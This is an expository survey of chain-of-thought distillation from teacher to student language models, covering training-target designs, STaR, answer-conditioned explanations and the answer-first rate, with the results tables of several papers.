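Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher. Their students were T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. The usual pipeline has four steps:

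1. Prompt the teacher with a few exemplars that contain explanations. Hsieh and colleagues used about ten.
2. Collect the teacher's explanation and answer for every training question. In one question, Jesse's room is 11 feet by 15, and she already has 16 square feet of carpet. How much more does she need? The explanation supplies the rule that area is length times width, and the answer is (11 × 15) − 16.
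3. Remove some of the explanations, usually with a correctness filter.
4. Train the student to produce what remains.

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, replaced the few-shot prompt with a zero-shot instruction to think step by step, because including eight exemplars in every prompt would have cost about eight times as much. They also applied a correctness filter. Hsieh and colleagues used no such filter and paired PaLM's explanations with human labels where available, so a student model could receive a correct label with an explanation that supports a wrong one.

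### Three designs for the training target

Write $x$ for the question, $e$ for the explanation and $y$ for the answer, as before. Training lowers a loss, which is large when the student gives a low probability to the text it should have produced. For one question, the three common designs have these losses:

$$L_{\text{explain-then-predict}} = -\log p(e \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, e)$$

$$L_{\text{predict-then-explain}} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(e \mid x, y)$$

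$$L_{\text{two tasks}} = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(e \mid x)$$

With explain-then-predict, the student must write an explanation for every new question, and a mistake in the explanation can make the answer wrong. The other two designs train the student to predict the answer directly from the question, $p(y \mid x)$, as ordinary training on labels does. In these designs the student can stop once it has answered, so the explanations can help only by changing its weights during training.

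In Hsieh and colleagues' two-task design, a marker before the question indicates whether the student should answer or explain, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count in the loss. When the explanation and answer form a single text, every word usually counts equally, so a one-word answer next to a 36-word explanation gets less than 3% of the weight.

Hsieh and colleagues compared two of the designs with ordinary training, using the 220-million-parameter student. The table gives accuracy in percent. SVAMP is a set of arithmetic word problems.

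| Training target | e-SNLI | ANLI | Commonsense | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Explain-then-predict | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Explaining first made almost no difference, while the two-task design gained six points on ANLI and one to three elsewhere. If the arithmetic answers are expressions, as in the carpet example, the student never has to calculate 11 × 15 and has less use for written steps, which could be why explaining first didn't help there.

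### Gains in 2022 and 2023

The two-task design also needed less data. A student trained this way on 12.5% of e-SNLI beat one trained on all the labels. It did the same with 25% of ANLI, 75% of the commonsense questions and 80% of SVAMP.

In the best-known result from Hsieh and colleagues, a 770-million-parameter student beat its teacher, PaLM, on ANLI with 80% of the training data, and a 220-million-parameter student beat it on e-SNLI with only 0.1%. However, PaLM was given just a few exemplars, so much of the students' advantage comes from being trained on the task. Ordinary training on e-SNLI labels could also match PaLM, though it took more data. The gap between the rows of the table is a better measure of what the explanations add.

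Ho and colleagues used explain-then-predict, with text-davinci-002 as the teacher and GPT-3 models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters as students. The table shows the largest student's percent accuracy on seven of their twelve tasks. The last column shows its accuracy after training on many explanations per question, 64 for the first two tasks and eight for the others.

| Task | Teacher | Student, labels only | One explanation | Many explanations |
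|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 78.9 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 64.7 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 40.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | – |
| Dates | 73.9 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 |
| Joining last letters | 56.0 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8 | 76.2 | 56.8 | – |
| StrategyQA | 53.6 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |

Training on explanations greatly improved accuracy on date questions but lowered it by 19 points on CommonsenseQA. This resembles the pattern for prompts, where explanations help when there are intermediate results to keep track of. The filter may have made the commonsense results worse. With a teacher that answers 62% of such questions correctly, the filter keeps only about that share of the training set and removes the questions that are hard for the teacher, while the student trained on labels was trained on all of them.

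Many test questions in these datasets share templates with the training questions, which could inflate the scores. Ho and colleagues repeated the tests with no template appearing in both sets and found that the student models still had meaningful reasoning ability.

Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, raised the GSM8K accuracy of T5 XXL (11 billion parameters) from 8.11% to 21.99% by training it on PaLM's explanations, and to 18.42% with GPT-3's. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that a given student model performed better when its teacher solved more problems.

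### Distillation from reasoning models

Since 2025, the usual teacher has been a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) credit DeepSeek with showing that training smaller models on such a model's outputs can greatly improve them. Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others then built large public collections of hard problems with solutions written by reasoning models, and filtered them for correctness and variety.

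These projects use explain-then-predict, the design that performed worst in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, but their aim is different. The early student models were classifiers for one task, so answering without explaining was an advantage. The newer ones have to solve competition problems that they couldn't solve without working through them.

Liu and colleagues tested whether distilled students reason like their teachers on new problems or revert to how they behaved before distillation. They had three distilled models answer competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, then compared each sentence's probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did. If the teacher and the original student roughly agreed but the distilled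 student gave a different, usually higher, probability, they counted the sentence as existing behavior that training had boosted.

On average, these two kinds made up more than 70% of sentences, so the students did carry the teacher's patterns over to new problems. In LIMO-v2, sentences that reflected boosted old habits were more common in right answers during the later part of the reasoning. In two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's, they were more common in wrong answers. These are correlations, and hard problems could produce both the errors and the boosted sentences.

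The same pipeline is now used to train agents. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro invented 3,000 tasks for copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. It then attempted them, writing out its reasoning before each action. Such tasks have no answer key, so Gemini 3 Pro also judged the attempts, using hints about the expected result that it didn't have while doing the task. It judged 2,322 attempts successful.

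Training on these raised Qwen3.5 9B's success rate on WebArena, which tests models on the same websites, from 31.0% to 41.5%. The teacher scored 51.2%. On business software that the training never covered, the student's success rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. The student learned from the teacher's actions as well as its reasoning, so the explanations account for only part of these gains. In their ablations, Lù and Reddy found a measurable gain from the reasoning.

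### Explanations as input to a classifier

A small model can also read explanations instead of learning to write them. Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023), in *FLamE*, trained GPT-3 to write explanations and RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, to classify with their help. They had only 16 training examples per label. For each question $x$, GPT-3 writes one explanation $e_{y'}$ for every possible label $y'$, including the wrong ones. RoBERTa reads the question with each explanation in turn and gives every label $y$ a score $f$. The highest score anywhere decides the answer:

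$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \max_{y'} f(y \mid x, e_{y'})$$

The table gives accuracy in percent on e-SNLI and on e-HANS, a set of inference questions built from templates. Babbage and Davinci are versions of GPT-3 with about 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters.

| Method | e-SNLI | e-HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci trained on labels only | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| RoBERTa classifier without explanations | 78.3 | 70.7 |
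| The same with Babbage's explanations | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| The same with Davinci's explanations | 84.3 | 71.9 |
| The same with human explanations at test time | 94.5 | 100.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.6 points over Babbage compares the whole system with Babbage alone. Adding Babbage's explanations brought no gain over the same kind of classifier without explanations, while adding Davinci's brought 6.0 points on e-SNLI and 1.2 on e-HANS. On e-HANS, text-davinci-002 with an ordinary few-shot prompt reached 85.7%, well above the full system. Human explanations usually reveal the label, so the scores with them aren't a realistic target.

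Zhou and colleagues then judged by hand whether Davinci's explanations justified the labels for 20 questions per condition. On e-SNLI, only 45% of the explanations written for the right label supported it. But 95% had the wording typical of that label, such as "not know" for neutral pairs and "implies" for entailment.

To test whether this wording mattered more than the content, they replaced nouns and some verbs in the explanations at random, so that "The man is smiling, not frowning" might become "The sailor is creating, not working". This changed RoBERTa's prediction for 4.5% of the e-SNLI questions and none of the e-HANS ones. Using an explanation from another question with the same label changed the prediction for 7.5% of the e-SNLI questions and 11.5% of the e-HANS ones.

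So the explanations could be nonsense about sailors without affecting most answers. That doesn't quite prove the label words were responsible, because RoBERTa still received the question as input, and Zhou and colleagues had combined it with a version that used no explanations. To test this, they would also need to remove the label words and keep the rest of each explanation.

It's also unclear how such words could help when GPT-3 writes an explanation for every label, since the neutral explanation should contain "not know" whether or not neutral is right. They may help because GPT-3 uses the matching wording less consistently when it explains a wrong label. Only 75% of its explanations for wrong labels had that wording, compared with 95% for right ones, and a trained classifier could detect the difference.

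### Why explanations help after the answer

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied what a small student model gains from explanations used as training targets. The teacher, Mistral 7B, was given the correct answers and wrote the explanations. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B. One question was whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, and the explanation was that bodybuilders are typically stronger, which could translate into a faster throw.

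They moved the explanation, shuffled its tokens (words and pieces of words), and cut it down to 15 tokens from an average of 36. To choose the 15, they estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in a version of GPT-2 trained to explain first. Averaged over the three students, the accuracies in percent were:

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
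| Explanation, then label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label, then explanation | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled explanation, then label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled explanation | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Label, then the 15 chosen tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

All three student models did better on every dataset when the explanation came after the label. At test time these models generate the answer before the explanation, so the gain can't come from working through the question in writing. The gain also doesn't depend on the logic of the explanation, since models trained on shuffled tokens did nearly as well as those trained on proper sentences.

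The gain depends on which words the student learns to predict. Words that merely resemble the label did not help. Words such as "strength", "throw" and "faster" connect the question to the answer, so a student that has to predict them probably learns which aspects of a question are relevant. On QuaRel, words that people picked as important helped less than automatically chosen ones, with an average accuracy of 73.4%. Extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain either, since writing a row of meaningless tokens before the label raised GPT-2's accuracy somewhat, but never to the level it reached with explanations.

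The sharp drop in accuracy when shuffled explanations come before the label is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. QuaRel questions have two options, so 32.9% is far below chance, and the students must often have failed to give a usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar failure when they masked most of an explanation that came before the label, as the students often generated mask tokens until they reached the length limit.

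The comparison of positions also has a weakness. The explanation about the pitcher begins "The answer is B because", so a student model trained to write this explanation first still gives its answer before any reasons.

These results rule out written reasoning as the cause of the gain on commonsense questions, but not on arithmetic. In Ho and colleagues' arithmetic and date problems, the student has to carry results from one step to the next, and shuffled steps after the answer probably wouldn't help with that. Explanations probably help students in two ways, by teaching them what is relevant and by letting them write out intermediate results, and only the second requires the explanation to come before the answer.

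### When good explanations make bad targets

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B to predict from medical records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. GPT-5.4 was given the correct label for each training record and wrote an explanation.

The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without it. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 504 combinations of target, model and settings, the mean was 0.734 for students trained on labels only, 0.604 for those that wrote a free-form explanation first, and 0.592 for those that wrote a three-step explanation first. More training data widened the gap between the label-only students and the others.

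Changing the order removed the problem. Su and colleagues trained both students again on the same explanations, placed before or after the label:

| Training target | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Explanation, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then explanation | 0.814 | 0.788 |

A clinical expert rated a sample of the explanations highly for accuracy and for sticking to the record. But medically sensible explanations name risk factors that many people who never develop dementia also have. The best student that explained before answering gave too much weight to general ill health and produced 86 false alarms, against 26 for the best student trained on labels. It had also learned from explanations written by a model that was given the outcome, but had to write its own without that information (see "How flawed explanations affect the models trained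 on them").

In a smaller test on cardiovascular disease, the student that explained first had a lower ROC-AUC than the student trained on labels (0.632 versus 0.669), but it detected more of the cases at the normal threshold (12.3% versus 2.9%).

Su and colleagues also put explanations into prompts, without any training. Five exemplars, each with a record, an explanation by GPT-5.4 and a probability, raised the mean ROC-AUC to 0.648, from 0.552 with a plain zero-shot prompt and 0.563 with one that asked for reasoning. They conclude that the explanations contain useful information and fail only as training targets.

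That conclusion requires a control they didn't run, the same five exemplars without explanations, because the records and probabilities alone might account for the gain. With the zero-shot reasoning prompt, Qwen3 8B never gave a probability above 0.35, but with exemplars it went up to 0.85. Exemplars that show a wider range of probabilities could reduce ties and so raise ROC-AUC, with or without explanations. Even with the exemplars, the score stayed well below the 0.734 that students reached by training on labels. The experiment on order is stronger evidence that the explanations aren't the problem, because it changed only the order.

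### Why a stronger teacher's explanation can be hard to learn from

Suppose a teacher model's explanation goes straight from the size of Jesse's room to "she needs 149 square feet". The step is correct, but a small student model may be unable to multiply and subtract at once. It can learn to write a number there without learning to calculate the right one. If the student explains before it answers, it then bases its answer on that number.

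Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose a way to detect such explanations before training. They show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution, have it finish the solution four times from each point, and count how often it reaches the right answer. On the same 1,000 solutions, a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion 91.9%. On the 500 solutions chosen as difficult, the rates were 48.0% and 84.8%.

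They then changed what the student learns from. Ordinary distillation rewards the student only for the exact token the teacher wrote, even if others would have done as well. Their alternative compares the student's probabilities $p$ for every possible next token $w$ with the teacher's probabilities $q$, and penalises the difference:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

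This training raised accuracy on olympiad mathematics by 4.3 points for the student with 0.6 billion parameters and by 2.6 points for the 1.7-billion student. It made no difference for the 4-billion student and lowered the 8-billion student's accuracy by one point. In a separate experiment, it beat ordinary distillation by 15.8 points on solutions that the student had trouble continuing and by 8.8 points on the others. So very small students seem to have the most trouble with a teacher's exact wording. But the test can't fully distinguish a badly suited explanation from a hard problem, because each problem had only one solution.

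Li and colleagues cite two 2025 papers with similar findings. Yuetai Li and colleagues found that small models can struggle to learn from solutions written by strong reasoners, and Chen Zhang and colleagues found that there can be an optimal teacher size for a given student. Liu and colleagues report that LIMO's developers also had poor results when they trained small models of around 7 billion parameters with the method that had worked for their main model.

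If unfamiliar explanations were the only problem, a student model should learn best from explanations it wrote itself. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Answer* by training Qwen3 8B on MuSiQue and testing it there and also on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that require linking facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

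| Training target | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| The student's own correct explanations | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Rewritten explanations | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Training the student on its own explanations improved its performance on MuSiQue less than training it on bare answers, but didn't harm its performance elsewhere as the answers did. In the best method, another model corrected the student's drafts against the passages, and the researchers kept the version that made an untrained copy of the student most confident of the right answer. This suggests that an explanation should add something new and still be easy for the student to follow. But the method also repaired explanations for questions the student had got wrong and gave extra weight to the final answer, so the gain didn't come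 only from how well the explanations suited the student.

Other results favour strong teachers. Lù and Reddy got a better student from Gemini 3 Pro than from the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, even though Flash supplied more training steps (22,707 against 16,353). Researchers also disagree about how to select explanations. GRAPE selects those to which the student already assigns high probability. Liu and colleagues favour those with many sentences that are probable under the teacher but not under the student, and report gains for students with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With no agreed rule, a developer can train the student on a small sample from each candidate teacher, with a labels-only run for comparison, before paying for the full set.

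## How flawed explanations affect the models trained on them

A teacher model usually can't solve every training question, so some are left without an explanation. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) filled these gaps by showing the model the right answer and asking for an explanation that reaches it. Many later training pipelines do the same. These explanations reach the right answer and often read well, but training on them can make a student model much worse at solving problems.

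### How STaR uses the answer

In STaR, the teacher and student are the same model, which trains on its own explanations. Each round has five steps:

1. Prompt the model with a few explained exemplars and have it explain and answer every training question.
2. Keep the explanations that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the right answer in the prompt and ask again. One exemplar asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and has "(CORRECT)" next to "grocery cart".
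4. Keep the new explanations that end in the right answer, but delete the hint from the question, as if the model had worked without it.
5. Train a fresh copy of the original model on both sets, and use it for the next round.

Without the hints, the model stops improving once it can't solve any new training questions. Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA it scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without hints and 72.5% with them. On GSM8K the three scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%, but there the hints supplied explanations for only 0.5% of the training questions.

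### Why the correctness filter passes these explanations

If a model wasn't shown the answer, passing the correctness filter is evidence that its reasoning was sound, but the evidence is weak when guessing is easy. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 of 100 questions with five options each and guesses on the other 60. About 12 guesses will be right, so the filter will keep about 52 explanations, about 12 of them (23%) unsound.

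If the prompt includes the answers to the 48 questions the model got wrong, the model can end every explanation correctly by copying them, and the filter will then keep all 48 whether or not the reasoning is sound. A right answer favoured sound reasoning by a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1 when the model had to guess among five options. That ratio falls close to 1 when the model can copy the answer, so passing the filter is almost no evidence of sound reasoning.

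Zelikman and colleagues found flawed explanations in their own results. A common pattern was to state that the answer must have a certain property, assert that the chosen option has it, and conclude that the option is correct, without giving a reason for the second step. They called filtering out bad reasoning an open problem, especially for yes-or-no questions.

Explanations written without seeing the answer can also harm the models trained on them. Instead of giving the model the answer as a hint, Zelikman and colleagues tried making its attempts more random so that more of them would succeed. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models did worse than those trained without hints or extra randomness.

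### A controlled comparison

In STaR, the hints also add new questions to the training set, so its results don't isolate the effect of showing the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) held the questions fixed. Qwen3 8B wrote explanations for the same mathematical problems with two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other also gave the right answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers applied the same correctness filter to both sets and kept the 935 problems that had a correct explanation in each. They trained two copies of Qwen3 8B with the same recipe, one on each set.

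The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and Minerva is a set of graduate-level problems in science and engineering.

| Test | Answer-blind training | Answer-conditioned training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Qwen3 8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so the answer-blind explanations did not measurably improve its score, and the answer-conditioned ones lowered it. The loss grew with difficulty, from nothing on the easiest level to about 20 points on the two hardest. It is far too large to be noise. In one run, the answer-blind student solved 86 problems that the answer-conditioned student missed, and missed only 8 that the answer-conditioned student solved. That is a gap of 15.6 points, with a standard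 error of $\sqrt{94}/500$, or 1.9 points.

Part of the accuracy loss came from unfinished solutions. The answer-conditioned student gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both answered, the answer-conditioned student was still 9.5 points less accurate.

#### Length, instructions and a single line

Answer-conditioned explanations were on average about 5,800 characters shorter than answer-blind ones, which could have explained the loss. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind explanation to the length of its counterpart and trained another student. That student scored 95.0%, so length wasn't the cause.

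The instruction given to the teacher mattered much more than whether it saw the answer. The next table gives the MATH-500 accuracy of students whose teacher always saw the answer but received different instructions.

| Instruction to the teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at this answer | 78.9% |
| Derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
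| Two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

Lee and colleagues say the instruction to derive first recovered about two-thirds of the loss, but by their figures it recovered 73%. Even with the neutral instructions, students scored about one percentage point below the 95.1% reached with answer-blind training.

To find out which explanations lowered the student's score, the researchers split the answer-conditioned set by where the answer appeared. It appeared within the first fifth of the text in 438 explanations, and later or not at all in the other 497. A student trained on the first group scored 64.2%, and one trained on the second scored 86.2%. Students trained on answer-blind explanations of the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems themselves didn't cause the gap.

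They then deleted the line where the answer first appeared in each of the 438 explanations, typically 1.4% of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, which closes 83% of the gap to the answer-blind student. The 83% is approximate because two other training runs on the unedited explanations scored 66.0% and 71.8%.

#### Other teachers, code and multiple choice

Answer-conditioned explanations also lowered the scores of students that hadn't written them. Training on explanations from two unrelated teachers, Llama-Nemotron 8B and GLM-Z1 9B, lowered Qwen3 8B's MATH-500 score by 14.8 and 10.2 points, respectively. With Qwen3 8B as the teacher and Qwen3 1.7B as the student, the average loss was 6.9 points, but the three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2.

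Another test copied STaR's procedure by adding answer-conditioned explanations only for problems that Qwen3 8B had failed. These explanations made up 45.8% of the training set. Adding them lowered accuracy to 91.2%, from 95.2% when the failed problems were left out.

For code, the teacher's prompt included a reference program instead of an answer, and the filter kept programs that passed their tests. Including the reference lowered the student's pass rate from 68.3% to 58.8% on MBPP+ and from 72.8% to 63.6% on HumanEval+, two sets of short programming tasks. The MBPP+ loss appeared in all three runs, ranging from 5.3 to 11.9 points. The HumanEval+ loss is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it is weak evidence by itself.

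Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2%. On MMLU, the scores were 54.8% and 54.0%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the harm is limited to tasks where a model must derive the answer.

Another possible explanation for the GPQA result is that the models did little reasoning before choosing an option, so the test couldn't have revealed damage to their reasoning. The untrained Qwen3 8B scored 41.9% in this test, whereas *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 58.1% for the same model.

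### The answer-first rate as an early warning

The effect of that single line suggests a check that developers can make before training. For an explanation $e$, let $\mathrm{pos}(e)$ be the point at which the right answer first appears, as a fraction of the explanation's length. If a 200-word explanation begins "The answer should be 18" and "18" is the fifth word, its position is 0.025. The answer-first rate of a set $C$ is the share of explanations with a position below 0.2:

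$$\mathrm{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{e \in C} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{pos}(e) < 0.2]$$

Here is a made-up set of five problems, each with two explanations:

| Problem | Position, answer-blind | Position, answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

One of the five answer-blind explanations has a position below 0.2, so the rate is 20%. Two of the five answer-conditioned ones do, so the rate is 40%, a rise of 20 percentage points. The rise is more informative than the rate, because an answer can appear early even when the model wasn't given it. The model may find the answer quickly and spend the rest of the text checking it, or the same number may occur in the question. In the experiment with Qwen3 8B, the rate was 26.6% for answer-blind explanations and 47.4% for answer-conditioned ones.

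Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own explanations. The table gives the rise in the answer-first rate, in points, and MATH-500 accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Rise in rate | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
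| Qwen3 8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

Across the eight models, the correlation between the rise in the answer-first rate and the loss of accuracy is 0.96. In a linear fit, each extra point of rise goes with about one point of lost accuracy. The researchers predicted the loss for four of the models before evaluating the students, and their predictions were off by 0.2 to 5.4 points.

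Eight models are a small sample, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, at 45.5 points, but both of its students fell below 5% accuracy, so it couldn't be used to test the prediction. The measure also can't detect harm that both kinds of training share. The last model in the table lost 12 points after training on its own answer-blind explanations.

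### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

If early answers do the damage, an obvious remedy is to tell the teacher not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues tested this with a Qwen3 model and questions that people had put to chatbots, each paired with a good response. The teacher saw the response and had to write reasoning that led to it. They measured the response's influence on the reasoning in three ways:

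- Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much the sight of the response reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of the reasoning.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the response.

Trajectory anchoring compares the model's uncertainty with and without the answer. Write $e_t$ for token $t$ of the explanation, $e_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $H$ for entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. Then

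$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|e|} \sum_t \left[ H(e_t \mid x, e_{<t}) - H(e_t \mid x, y, e_{<t}) \right]$$

The table shows the results on a common scale, on which lower scores mean less influence.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| A more forceful version | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
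| Outline first, then explain | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but made the reasoning depend more on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and so can't stop thinking of one. To avoid writing the answer, the model may have to keep track of it. The analogy is plausible, but the measurements don't show how the model avoids the answer.

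In their own remedy (the last row), the teacher first writes an outline of labelled steps, such as "plan" and "evaluate", without specific results. It then writes the full reasoning from this outline, still with access to the answer.

The effect on students was mixed. Qwen3 8B's score on a test of long conversations fell from 38.2 with neutral explanations to 35.5 with hidden answers and 33.0 with the more forceful instruction, but its scores on three other tests, including one of instruction following, rose slightly. On AIME 2025, the model scored 70.0% before training and 33.3% after training on neutral answer-conditioned explanations. With outlines, it scored only 40.0%, or 44.2% when the researchers also trained the teacher to use them. Some of the fall could have come from the choice of questions, because the training set contained little mathematics of this difficulty and the AIME comparison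 had no student trained on answer-blind explanations.

These results seem to conflict with the success of the instruction to derive the answer first, which also told the teacher to hold the answer back. But that instruction emphasised deriving the answer, while the other mainly emphasised holding it back. The tasks also differ, since a mathematical answer is a number that the teacher can set aside, while a chatbot's response is a whole text that the reasoning has to lead up to. Either difference might explain the results, but nobody has tested both instructions on the same task.

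Telling a teacher to hide the answer also makes the answer-first rate less useful, because a teacher that follows the instruction will have a low rate even if the answer still steers every step. The rate is therefore best measured under an ordinary prompt, and a developer shouldn't choose prompts just because they lower it.

### Students that learned from the wrong explanations

Other experiments seem to show that the content of training explanations hardly matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote a log of the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, would take. The researchers could check every line of these logs with a program.

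They then swapped the logs between mazes, so each maze had the right path but a search log from another maze. Models trained on one type of maze solved 10.0% of new ones when trained only on paths, 79.9% with correct logs and 83.3% with swapped logs. For a second type of maze, the figures were 56.2% with correct logs and 89.1% with swapped logs. The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log.

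Mixing correct and swapped logs worked less well. As the researchers increased the share of swapped logs in a smaller training set, accuracy fell and then recovered. They conclude that the logs need to be consistent rather than correct.

The result doesn't carry over fully to a pretrained model. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mazes, with the logs written out in sentences, it solved nearly all mazes of the familiar type whatever it had trained on. Two unfamiliar types were more informative:

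| Training data | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct logs | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped logs | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped logs gave much better results than no training. But training on paths alone also gave much better results, and it outperformed training on swapped logs for both types of maze. For this model, adding swapped logs didn't help, while adding correct logs helped with one type of maze and hurt with the other.

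#### Longer calculations

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on synthetic word problems. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. As with the mazes, a program could check each step of a written solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training solutions | All lengths up to 15 | Exactly 15 operations | 20 operations |
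|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| None, only answers | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

The 81.7% for swapped solutions comes from short problems, so it is less like the maze result than it looks. Models trained on swapped solutions correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations but only a fifth of those with 15. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%. Training without solutions worked better than training with swapped ones.

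Shuffling is milder than it sounds, because it affected only the first sentences of a solution and kept their names and numbers in the text, where the model could still use them. None of the solutions written by models trained this way passed the checker, but with 30% of the sentences shuffled, these models did far better on long problems than models trained only on answers. An explanation can therefore help a model even if it isn't a valid derivation.

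Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes and word problems differ because the harder word problems need more steps in sequence, whereas the unfamiliar mazes had a different structure on a grid of the same size. A model may compute a short chain of steps internally, but it has to write out a longer one.

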